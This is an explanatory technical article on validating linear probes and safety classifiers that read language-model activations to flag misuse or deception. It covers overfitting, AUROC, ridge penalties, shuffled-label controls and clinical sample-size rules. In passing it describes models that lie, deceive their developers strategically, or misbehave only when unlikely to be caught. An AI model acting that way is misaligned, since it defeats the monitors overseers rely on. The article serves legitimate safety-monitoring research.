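# Validating linear probes and safety classifiers trained on small labelled datasets

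## What a probe is and what validating one means

A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that takes its input from inside a neural network. In a language model, it uses some of the numbers the model computes while processing a text to estimate, for example, whether a request is harmful or a reply is deceptive. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for image-recognition networks. They trained each probe separately from the network so that the training could not change the network, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs may overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns in its training examples, and that its readings would then be meaningless.

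Developers now use probes to flag misuse of their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a first stage screens the model's internal numbers for signs of misuse and a second classifier decides on whatever the first flags, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Validating such a probe means measuring its performance on examples that played no part in building it. What a good result means depends a great deal on where those examples came from.

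### From a transcript to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation for the 8-billion-parameter model. A 500-token transcript therefore produces 500 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 65 million.

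A probe uses very few of these activations. The developer picks one layer, often somewhere near the middle, and reduces the 500 activations at that layer to a single vector. The simplest way is to keep only the activation at the last token, on the theory that the model has by then gathered information from the earlier tokens. Another way is to average over all tokens. A third is to take the maximum, either of each coordinate across tokens or by scoring every token separately and keeping the highest score.

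The choice can matter a good deal. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Averaging worked well and using the last token consistently worked badly, probably because the evidence was scattered over the whole conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had trouble with averaging when looking for disguised requests about biological weapons, because the dangerous passage in a long prompt may be too short to affect the average much.

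Now suppose that a developer has 300 transcripts from a model of this size, 150 labelled deceptive and 150 labelled honest, and has reduced each to one vector of 4,096 numbers from one of the 32 layers. The usual way to turn these into a probe is logistic regression. It gives every coordinate a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and adds an offset *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*x*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

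A fixed curve then converts the score into a probability:

probability of "deceptive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training finds the weights and offset that make the known labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of the penalties for all the transcripts, where each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. A transcript adds 0.11 to the sum if its correct label received a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it received 0.1, so confident mistakes carry large penalties.

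Each transcript is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the points that score exactly 0 form a flat boundary. The score measures how far a point lies from the boundary and on which side. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving a point parallel to the boundary leaves its score unchanged. The probe therefore registers differences between transcripts along only one direction, and training has to find that direction by setting 4,097 numbers from 300 labels.

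### Why developers read activations

A safety classifier is any model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or safe, and a probe is one kind. The other common kind is a second language model that reads the text. A developer either trains it further on labelled examples or prompts it to judge whether the exchange is harmful. This second model must process the whole text itself, which adds to running costs. Cunningham and colleagues report an increase of about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, filters inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe adds only one weighted sum, because the monitored model has already computed the activations the probe uses.

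Using a probe reduces accuracy less than one might expect. The better linear probes in the same experiments performed about as well as a dedicated text classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were comparable overall to medium-sized text classifiers while using roughly a millionth of the computation. The gap was clearer when only one false alarm was allowed per hundred low-stakes conversations. Their best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best text-reading model caught 55%. Many developers therefore use a probe first and a language model second. Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors by passing the 8% of cases that a probe left uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

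A second reason to use probes is that they might detect deception that text classifiers miss. If a model lies competently, the transcript reads like an honest one, so a classifier that sees only the text has little evidence of the lie. The activations might still differ. Whether they do in the cases that matter is an open question, and it is hard to settle because labelled examples are scarce.

### Why labels are scarce

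A computer can fit a linear probe to 300 vectors quickly, but obtaining the 300 labels is slow. The first obstacle is that real misbehaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, expect developers to have thousands of examples of good behaviour and perhaps one to three verified examples of bad behaviour. Training may have removed most of the bad behaviour, or the model may misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught.

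Developers can get round this by provoking the behaviour, for instance by instructing a model to lie, but then the labels become doubtful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To apply that label, a person has to judge what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. A model that plays a liar on request may only be following instructions. One trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be responding by reflex. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false statement is an honest mistake. Distinguishing these cases from strategic deception takes careful experiments on individual transcripts, and few projects can do that for hundreds of them.

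Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, note that every new model and every new area of harm calls for a retrained probe and new labels, though some probes and labels can be reused on a new model. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, made by further training the same base. On the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set, the probes separated harmful from safe requests about as well as before. Labels on requests can also be reused, since a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, but labels on a model's own deceptive replies cannot, because the next model will write different replies. Even a reused probe needs some new labelled examples to show that it still works.

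Labelled examples are scarcest for properties of a model's own behaviour, because nobody can produce, on demand, a genuine attempt by a model to deceive its developers. Harmful requests are easier to obtain because a language model can write them. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, and Wu and Wei trained on as many as a million examples, with error falling towards a floor as the number of labels grew.

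### Counting the errors

To act as an alarm, a probe needs a threshold, a score above which it flags a transcript. Suppose that the developer sets one and tries the probe on 200 new transcripts, half of them deceptive, with this (invented) result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of deceptive transcripts that the probe flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that it flags, here 5%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers the true positive rate too, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

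Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three deceptive transcripts score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and three honest ones score 1.2, −0.8 and −1.5. They form nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, and the deceptive one scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 100 transcripts of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.94 means that the probe orders 9,400 of them correctly. An improvement from 0.94 to 0.97 halves the number of wrongly ordered pairs even though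 it looks small, which is one reason Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC instead.

Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can't show whether examples given a probability of 0.9 are positive about 90% of the time. It also averages over thresholds no developer would use. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues selected had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but none of their probes caught even half of the high-stakes conversations in the test sets at a false positive rate of 1%.

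### Three claims behind one number

Suppose, then, that the developer reports an AUROC of 0.94. A reader may take that number as support for any of these claims:

1. The probe works on more data of the same kind.
2. The probe works on other data.
3. The probe detects the property it is named after.

Internal validation tests the claim about data of the same kind as the training data. The test transcripts come from the same model, the same sort of prompts and the same labellers as the training transcripts. The only strict condition is that the probe was not trained on them. The probe's score on its own 300 training transcripts supports none of the three claims, because a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit 300 labels even if there is no real pattern in the data.

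External validation tests whether a probe works on data from a different source, period or setting. Good internal results do not guarantee good external ones. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which any deployed model will receive. They also found that broad generalisation required both a new probe design and more varied training data.

The claim that a probe detects the property it is named after is the hardest to test, and the name is weak evidence for it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, and reports that developers had presented some of them as deception probes although the training examples had in effect trained them to detect lies. The two differ because true statements can also deceive. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests also flagged between 29% and 42%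 of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. In the running example, the developer may have obtained all 150 deceptive transcripts by instructing the model to lie. A probe that responds to the instruction would then look excellent on any further transcripts made the same way.

A probe can succeed on data from other settings without detecting the property it was meant to detect. In *Rift* (2026), a paper on signs of deception in language models, a probe trained on examples of a small model's lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. However, the lies in all three subjects followed a common template, and the probe may have learned to recognise that template. A probe may also respond to the right property but miss it in a long document. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical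 review of the method, that recovering a property from the activations does not show that the model uses it.

The argument that a probe need only go off at the right times, whatever it responds to, has some force for harmful requests but is much weaker for deception. For harmful requests, a developer can collect test cases from many sources and check the probe against them. For deception, nobody yet has confirmed examples of the most dangerous cases, as Smith and colleagues argue, so confidence that the probe would catch them has to rest partly on reasons for thinking that it detects deception itself.

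### The parallel in medicine

Medicine has used statistical tools of the same form for decades. A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition or will develop one. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the current reporting guideline for such models, lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for fractures among the best known. Many clinical models are regressions, which multiply age, blood pressure and other predictors by weights, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. The probe does the same arithmetic with 4,096 coordinates as its predictors. Clinical samples are often of similar size too, with a few hundred patients, only some of whom had the outcome.

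The parallel with clinical models is imperfect. A clinical model typically has a dozen or so predictors, chosen for medical reasons, whereas a probe uses thousands of activation coordinates, most of which have no obvious individual meaning. A biopsy can often settle whether a tumour was malignant, but no comparable test exists for deceptive intent. People seeking help with a cyberattack also rewrite their prompts to evade detection, while patients generally don't try to manipulate their test results. However, probe developers can generate new transcripts in an afternoon, and hospitals can't collect data from new patients that quickly.

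Medicine has a longer tradition of asking how such models fail on new patients, and has methods for finding out, though its own practice has often been poor. Researchers published at least 731 studies of prediction models for covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic, and Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found prediction studies badly designed or incompletely reported. They also warn that in machine learning "validation" can refer to the data used for tuning a model's settings, while clinical researchers generally mean the evaluation of a finished model. Even in the clinical sense, they write, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A model may perform well in one hospital and badly in the next, or in the same hospital ten years later, and each evaluation covers only the patients and the period its data came from.

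## Overfitting when there are more dimensions than examples

A probe with 4,097 parameters can fit the labels of all 300 training transcripts even if the developer shuffles the labels at random. This follows from geometry, whatever the language model, layer or transcripts, as long as there are no duplicate transcripts. Many probes trained under these conditions still work on new data, which is harder to explain.

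### Why any labelling fits

Labelled points are separable if some flat boundary divides the two classes without error. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, unless the points lie on one line. With four points, some labelling always fails, such as a square whose opposite corners share a label. A flat boundary in *d* dimensions can separate up to *d* + 1 points under every labelling if the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on.

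Requiring a score of exactly +1 on every deceptive transcript and −1 on every honest one gives 300 linear equations, one per transcript, in 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the offset). If the equations are independent, they have infinitely many solutions for any pattern of +1s and −1s, because 3,797 unknowns remain free. These solutions all give the same scores on the training transcripts but can give different scores on new ones.

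The statistician Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with larger numbers of points, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let C(*n*, *N*) be the number of separable labellings of *n* points when the boundary has *N* adjustable numbers. Now add one point. For some labellings of the old points, a separating boundary can pass through the new point, and nudging it to either side puts the new point in either class. Each of these labellings therefore produces two, and each of the others produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so C(*n*, *N* − 1) labellings produce two, and

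C(*n* + 1, *N*) = C(*n*, *N*) + C(*n*, *N* − 1)

Working back to a single point, which has two labellings, gives

C(*n*, *N*) = 2 × [(*n*−1 choose 0) + (*n*−1 choose 1) + … + (*n*−1 choose *N*−1)]

The offset counts as an adjustable number, so *N* is *d* + 1, or 4,097 here. When *n* is at most *N*, the formula gives 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. At *n* = 2*N* it gives exactly half of 2ⁿ. The developer would need 8,194 transcripts, 27 times as many as in the example, before the probe had an even chance of failing to fit a random labelling perfectly.

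*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies large samples with normally distributed inputs. In this setting, balanced random labels become separable once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples. Fewer dimensions are enough if the inputs predict the labels or the classes are unbalanced. For example, when 90% of the labels are positive, the number of dimensions only needs to be about a quarter of the number of examples. Real activations behave similarly. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the training data at 28 layers for each of six datasets and succeeded in 152 of the 168 cases, though this count is rough because the fitting procedure did not always converge.

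### Why training then has no end

Logistic regression has no best solution on separable data. Suppose some weights put every transcript on the correct side of the boundary with a score of 2. Each transcript then adds 0.13 to the sum that training tries to minimise. Doubling all the weights and the offset leaves the boundary in place but raises the scores to 4, so each transcript adds only 0.018. At a score of 20, it adds two billionths. As the weights grow, the sum keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. Candès and Sur cite a theorem of Albert and Anderson that a finite solution exists only if the two classes overlap.

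Software still returns the weights it had reached when it stopped. These weights depend on the stopping rule and tend to produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the quantity being minimised. Because the penalty grows with the size of the weights, training settles on a finite solution. A developer sets the multiple, called lambda (λ), and can make the penalty anywhere from negligible to overwhelming.

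### What the penalty does in each direction

The penalty also determines which of the many possible boundaries the probe learns. This is easiest to see in linear regression, which minimises squared errors and has an exact solution. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives that solution as follows.

First rotate the axes to the principal directions of the activations, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Then subtract the averages from the coordinates and from the target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. If example *j* has coordinate *zⱼ* along some direction and target value *fⱼ*, the weight *w* for that direction minimises

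Σ (*w zⱼ* − *fⱼ*)² + λ*w*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = Σ *zⱼfⱼ* / (Σ *zⱼ*² + λ), and dividing top and bottom by the number of examples *n* gives

*w* = covariance / (variance + λ/*n*)

The covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Even if a direction is unrelated to the target, the sample covariance has a typical size equal to the standard deviation of the coordinate times that of the target, divided by √*n*. Without a penalty, the formula divides this covariance by the variance, so the weight grows without limit as the activations vary less along the direction.

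Suppose we have 300 examples, each labelled +1 or −1. The data have high variance along one direction, which is informative about the label, and low variance along the other, which is unrelated to it.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with label | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, informative | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 1.2 | 0.006 |

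Without the penalty, the weight on noise is about six times the weight on the signal. The penalty reduces the signal's weight by only a tenth, but shrinks the noise weight to about a thirtieth of the signal's. A real probe has hundreds or thousands of low-variance directions, so without a penalty its weight vector can consist almost entirely of noise.

### A test on Llama-2

Emneby and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether real probes fail in this way. They used Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. They gave it 8,000 prompts stating that a named person "was born in 19", which the model completes with the decade digit. Their probes predicted the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name.

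They then tested whether each probe's direction affects what the model does. For a pair of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, they replaced the first person's coordinate along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its answer should move to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer after the swap and the second person's decade. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the results of such swaps.

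| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty had by far the smallest prediction error, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction halved the loss, and that direction was much closer to the one trained on swaps (26 degrees away, compared with 85 for the probe without a penalty). The effect is still modest, since the typical error (the square root of the loss) fell only from 3.7 decades to 2.7.

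The prediction errors in the table come from the same 8,000 prompts that the researchers used to fit the probes, because the main experiments had no split into training and test data. In one check with an 80/20 split, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. The ridge probe was therefore also the better predictor on new prompts. The unpenalised probe's increase matches textbook theory. For least squares with normally distributed inputs, the error on new data is about 1/(1 − *d*/*n*)² times the training error. With 4,096 dimensions (*d*) and 6,400 training prompts (*n*), that factor is 7.7, and the observed factor was about 7.6.

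An ordinary test on new prompts would therefore have exposed the bad probe in Llama-2, but not the one in the other network they studied, a toy transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per activation. This network predicts sequences produced by a process with three hidden states, and the probes recovered its running estimate of the current state. The researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which removed sampling noise. The unpenalised probe was nearly perfect, yet steering with it had almost no effect (an intervention loss of 0.214, against 0.002 for the ridge probe). A single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of its squared weight. When the researchers held some sequences out, the unpenalised probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe. A direction with very little variance can evidently contain real information that the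 network does not use.

Large weights on directions with little variance are risky if the data change, because the probe multiplies any small shift along those directions by a large number. If the data stay the same, such weights might not matter for a probe used as an alarm, since it only has to predict.

The evidence for the ridge penalty has limits. Emneby and colleagues chose lambda from about a dozen candidates by comparing intervention loss, so they did not show that a lambda chosen for predictive accuracy would steer equally well. They used one large model, and their theory covers the prediction of continuous quantities such as birth years. Most safety probes use logistic regression, and nobody has done the equivalent experiment for it. A penalty is even more necessary there because of the problem with separable data.

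### Why separable data can still give good probes

A probe that can fit any labels is often still useful on new transcripts, and the case of very large lambda shows why. As lambda grows, the variance in the formula stops mattering, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. With equally many deceptive and honest transcripts, the weight vector then points from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. The same holds for logistic regression. A probe built directly from these two averages, with its boundary halfway between them, is called a difference-of-means probe, and its accuracy is easy to calculate.

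Assume that activations are normally distributed around their class averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the true averages are 4 standard deviations apart. A developer who knew these averages would put the boundary halfway between them, 2 standard deviations from each, and would classify Φ(2), or 98%, of new transcripts correctly. Φ(*t*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *t* standard deviations above its mean.

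With 150 transcripts per class, the developer has only estimates. Each coordinate of an estimated average has a variance of 1/150, so each coordinate of the difference has a variance of 2/150, and over *d* coordinates the squared length of the error comes to about 2*d*/150. In many dimensions a random error is almost perpendicular to the true difference. The estimated difference therefore has a squared length of about 16 + 2*d*/150, and the accuracy on new transcripts is

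Φ(16 / (2√(16 + 2*d*/150)))

| Dimensions | Angle between estimated and true direction | Accuracy on new transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5° | 98% |
| 100 | 16° | 97% |
| 1,000 | 42° | 93% |
| 4,096 | 62° | 83% |

Even with 4,096 dimensions and a direction that is 62 degrees off, the probe classifies 83% of new transcripts correctly, because the errors in thousands of coordinates partly cancel while the real difference always moves the score the same way. On the training transcripts, the same probe would misclassify only about one in 75,000. A probe trained on shuffled labels would misclassify about one in 9,000 training transcripts and half of new ones. Training accuracy is close to 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to check whether the probe has learned a real difference.

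The assumption that activations vary equally in every direction is too pessimistic. In the Llama-2 data, the variance was 25,570 along the highest-variance direction, 3.8 along the ridge probe's direction and 0.02 along the unpenalised probe's. Low variance reduces a direction's effect twice, because the direction adds less error to the estimated averages and new transcripts also vary less along it. We can therefore replace *d* with an effective dimension, which weights each direction by the squared ratio of its variance to the variance along the true difference. A direction with a tenth of that variance counts as a hundredth of a dimension. If 100 directions have that variance and the other 3,996 have a tenth of it, the effective dimension is only 140, and the probe gets 97% of new transcripts right.

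Separability does not depend on how much the data vary in each direction, provided they vary at all. The 3,996 low-variance directions let the boundary fit arbitrary labels just as well as high-variance ones would. If the data had no variance in those directions, they would lie in a subspace, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that Cover's theorem then applies with the subspace's smaller dimension. For 300 points in 100 dimensions, the formula makes fewer than one in a hundred million random labellings separable. A tiny amount of variation in the remaining directions makes every labelling separable, but hardly affects a probe that gives those directions little weight. This is why many probes generalise even though their training data are perfectly separable.

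Directions with more variance than the informative one have the opposite effect. One with a hundred times the variance counts as 10,000 dimensions, so a few of them can ruin a difference-of-means probe. A moderate ridge penalty deals with both problems. Where a direction's variance is much larger than λ/*n*, the formula divides by roughly that variance, which reduces the direction's weight. Where the variance is much smaller, the formula divides by roughly λ/*n* instead, which keeps the weight small.

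### Choosing lambda

The best value of lambda depends on how strong the signal is and where it lies, so theory alone can't determine it. Developers usually try many values and keep the one that does best on separate validation data. Gao and colleagues tested this method with logistic probes for properties such as sarcasm, hate speech and factual truth, on six language models and six datasets. They trained each probe on 64% of the data with 100 different values of lambda. After choosing the value with the highest accuracy on a further 16%, they refitted the probe on both parts and tested it on the remaining 20%.

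At the best layer, the tuned probes averaged 86.6% accuracy, 3.1 percentage points more than probes with the penalty fixed at scikit-learn's default. Averaged over all layers, the gain was 3.5 points. Tuned probes also beat difference-of-means probes, by 4.0 points at the best layer and 7.2 over all layers, as one would expect if some high-variance directions are irrelevant to the label. These are useful gains for a method that takes a few seconds of computing and needs no new labels.

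The tuned probes were also more stable. The researchers retrained each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for probes with a fixed penalty, and the tuned probes did better in 15 of 18 model-dataset combinations.

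Both figures make the directions look better established than they are, because any two of the training runs share about four-fifths of their examples and therefore most of their chance errors. With the same overlap, difference-of-means probes trained on shuffled labels would reach a cosine of 0.80. With two separate samples, the cosine for shuffled labels would be near 0. In the example with means 4 standard deviations apart, separate samples would give a cosine of 0.23 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.92 for an effective dimension of 100. A developer can check whether 0.81 is good by repeating the exercise with shuffled labels. Stability alone is also a poor reason to prefer a probe, because the difference-of-means probes were on average more stable than the tuned ones but less accurate.

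A probe can detect accurately even if its direction is not unique. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a small Gemma model was making up its answers. They trained a probe with a penalty on the absolute sizes of its weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. On biomedical questions, a probe that kept only 8 of 348,160 features had an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out answers. Yet only 2 of the 8 were among the top 8 features under a ridge penalty, and all 8 were strongly correlated with features that the probe had discarded. Retraining on resampled data also changed which features the probe kept. The probe could serve as a detector, but it would be wrong to conclude that only those 8 features are related to the model's hallucinations.

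### What random labels can show

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) also used random labels to test probes. Hewitt and Liang worried that probes were learning grammar themselves instead of finding it in the language model. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they invented a control task in which each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can solve the control task in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

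A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could easily have come from memorising words. The right ridge penalty raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, as did training on fewer sentences in the part-of-speech task. Dropout, a popular alternative that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

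Later researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations contain the identity of the word, so any competent probe should be able to learn a random label for each word, and its success need not count against it. This objection is sound, so selectivity measures only how much a probe could achieve by memorising words.

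Even that use depends on words recurring in new sentences, so it does not carry over to the 300 transcripts, which don't recur. If every transcript gets its own random label, a probe's test score will be close to chance no matter how badly it overfits, because nothing it memorised in training appears in the test set. Shuffled labels can still help to detect a fault in the procedure and show how high a score luck alone can produce. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether a model had answered a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.49 over all layers, but at the best layer for each model and style of question it averaged 0.56 and once reached 0.62. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, which is clearly better than luck, but a developer who reports the best of 32 layers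 should compare the result with something like 0.56, not 0.50.

The test with shuffled labels does not establish the same paper's conclusion that its probes detect correctness and not some spurious pattern. Shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and everything else, including shortcuts, so a probe that relied on the topic of the question would also have failed on shuffled labels.

To test whether a probe relies on more than a particular shortcut, researchers can shuffle labels only among examples that share the same value of the shortcut feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model answering directly will get the right answer when an activation from its written reasoning is inserted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting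 position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than that of these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they had learned more than position.

The developer with 300 transcripts could do the same for topic by shuffling the "deceptive" and "honest" labels within each topic. This would not work for the instruction to lie if all 150 deceptive transcripts contain it and none of the honest ones do, because each group would have only one kind of label and shuffling would change nothing. To rule out the instruction as a shortcut, the developer would need new transcripts in which some models lie without being told to or stay honest despite being told to lie.

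## How many labelled examples are enough

Before collecting data, clinical statisticians use the number of predictors and the expected strength of the signal to calculate how many examples a model needs. Machine-learning researchers usually train on more and more examples and measure how the error falls. For a probe with 4,096 inputs, the clinical calculation gives tens of thousands of examples. In experiments, the number needed ranges from about a hundred to more than a hundred thousand, depending on the property being probed, the language model and the design of the probe.

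### The rule of ten and what replaced it

For decades, medical researchers followed a rule of thumb that logistic regression needs at least ten events per variable. "Events" are the cases in the smaller class, and "variables" are the coefficients, except the offset. Under this rule, the 150 deceptive transcripts in the running example would be enough for a probe with at most 15 inputs. A probe with 4,096 inputs would need 40,960 deceptive transcripts and at least as many honest ones.

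The rule of ten events per variable had little evidence behind it. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compared three well-known simulation studies, and only one supported the rule. Another found serious problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and the third found them even above ten. Van Smeden and colleagues then simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets each. A few separable datasets could dominate the results, because their coefficients depend on when the fitting software stops, and different ways of detecting and removing these datasets led to quite different conclusions. The errors also depended on factors the rule doesn't account for. For instance, adding cases to the larger class reduced the bias in the coefficients, even though the number of events per variable stayed the same.

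At a 2018 symposium, Riley, Snell and colleagues presented a replacement method for calculating sample size in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model based on expected shrinkage*. A model fitted to too few cases gives scores that are too extreme, and multiplying them by a shrinkage factor *S* below 1 corrects this on average. The developer chooses the smallest acceptable *S*, usually 0.9, and calculates how many cases are needed to reach it.

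The derivation is short. Let *L* be twice the amount by which the predictors reduce the sum of penalties that logistic regression minimises. A useless predictor still adds about 1 to *L* by chance, so with *p* predictors the genuine share of the improvement is roughly

*S* = 1 − *p*/*L*

The Cox-Snell R², a measure of fit, is defined as 1 − e^(−*L*/*n*) for *n* cases. On the training data it comes out too high, at about R²/*S*, where R² is the value to expect on new data. Therefore *L* = −*n* ln(1 − R²/*S*), and substituting this into the first equation gives

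*n* = *p* / ((*S* − 1) ln(1 − R²/*S*))

When the two classes are equally common, R² can't exceed 0.75. An R² of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores in each class are normally distributed. With R² = 0.5 and *S* = 0.9, the formula gives a sample size of about 123 cases for 10 predictors and about 50,500 for 4,096.

The full method has two further criteria, and the developer takes the largest of the three answers. One limits how far R², as a share of its maximum, falls between the training data and new data. The other requires enough cases to estimate the overall share of positives. With the usual margins of 0.05 and equally common classes, the three give:

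| Criterion | 10 predictors | 4,096 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Scores need shrinking by at most 10% | 123 | 50,500 |
| Measure of fit falls by at most 0.05 | 186 | 76,000 |
| Share of positives known to within 0.05 | 385 | 385 |

The last criterion is irrelevant to the running example, because the developer decided that half the transcripts would be deceptive.

These criteria can require fewer or more events per predictor than the rule of ten. In an example from the review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a model with 19 predictors and a fairly strong signal needs 488 cases, or just under five events per predictor. According to *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, a model with ten predictors and a weak signal needs 749 cases when the classes are equal in size, or about 37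 events per predictor.

The formula underestimates how many examples are needed when the signal is strong. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, ran simulations with ten predictors to find the sample size at which scores needed shrinking by no more than 10% on average, and by more than 20% in at most a fifth of models. When 10% of cases were positive and the AUROC was 0.75, the simulations gave a sample size of 1,267 and the formula gave 1,143. When the AUROC was 0.90, the simulations gave 693, almost double the formula's 366. At the formula's sample size, 35% of the models in the 0.90 setting showed signs of near-separation, such as extremely large scores. Liang and colleagues consider near-separation a plausible cause of the underestimate.

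### Why 4,096 inputs don't count as 4,096

The formula behind the figure of 50,500 assumes logistic regression without a penalty. Nobody should train a probe that way here, because the fit has no finite solution for 300 separable transcripts. The formula is also designed to give scores of the right size, but a good AUROC only requires scores that rank the transcripts well.

A ridge penalty also changes what to count when calculating events per variable. In the linear regression of the previous section, the penalty multiplies the weight along each direction by variance / (variance + λ/*n*). A multiplier of 1 leaves the weight free to fit the data, and a multiplier near 0 holds it close to zero. The sum of the multipliers is the effective degrees of freedom. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) accepts this sum in place of the number of variables as the denominator of events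 per variable.

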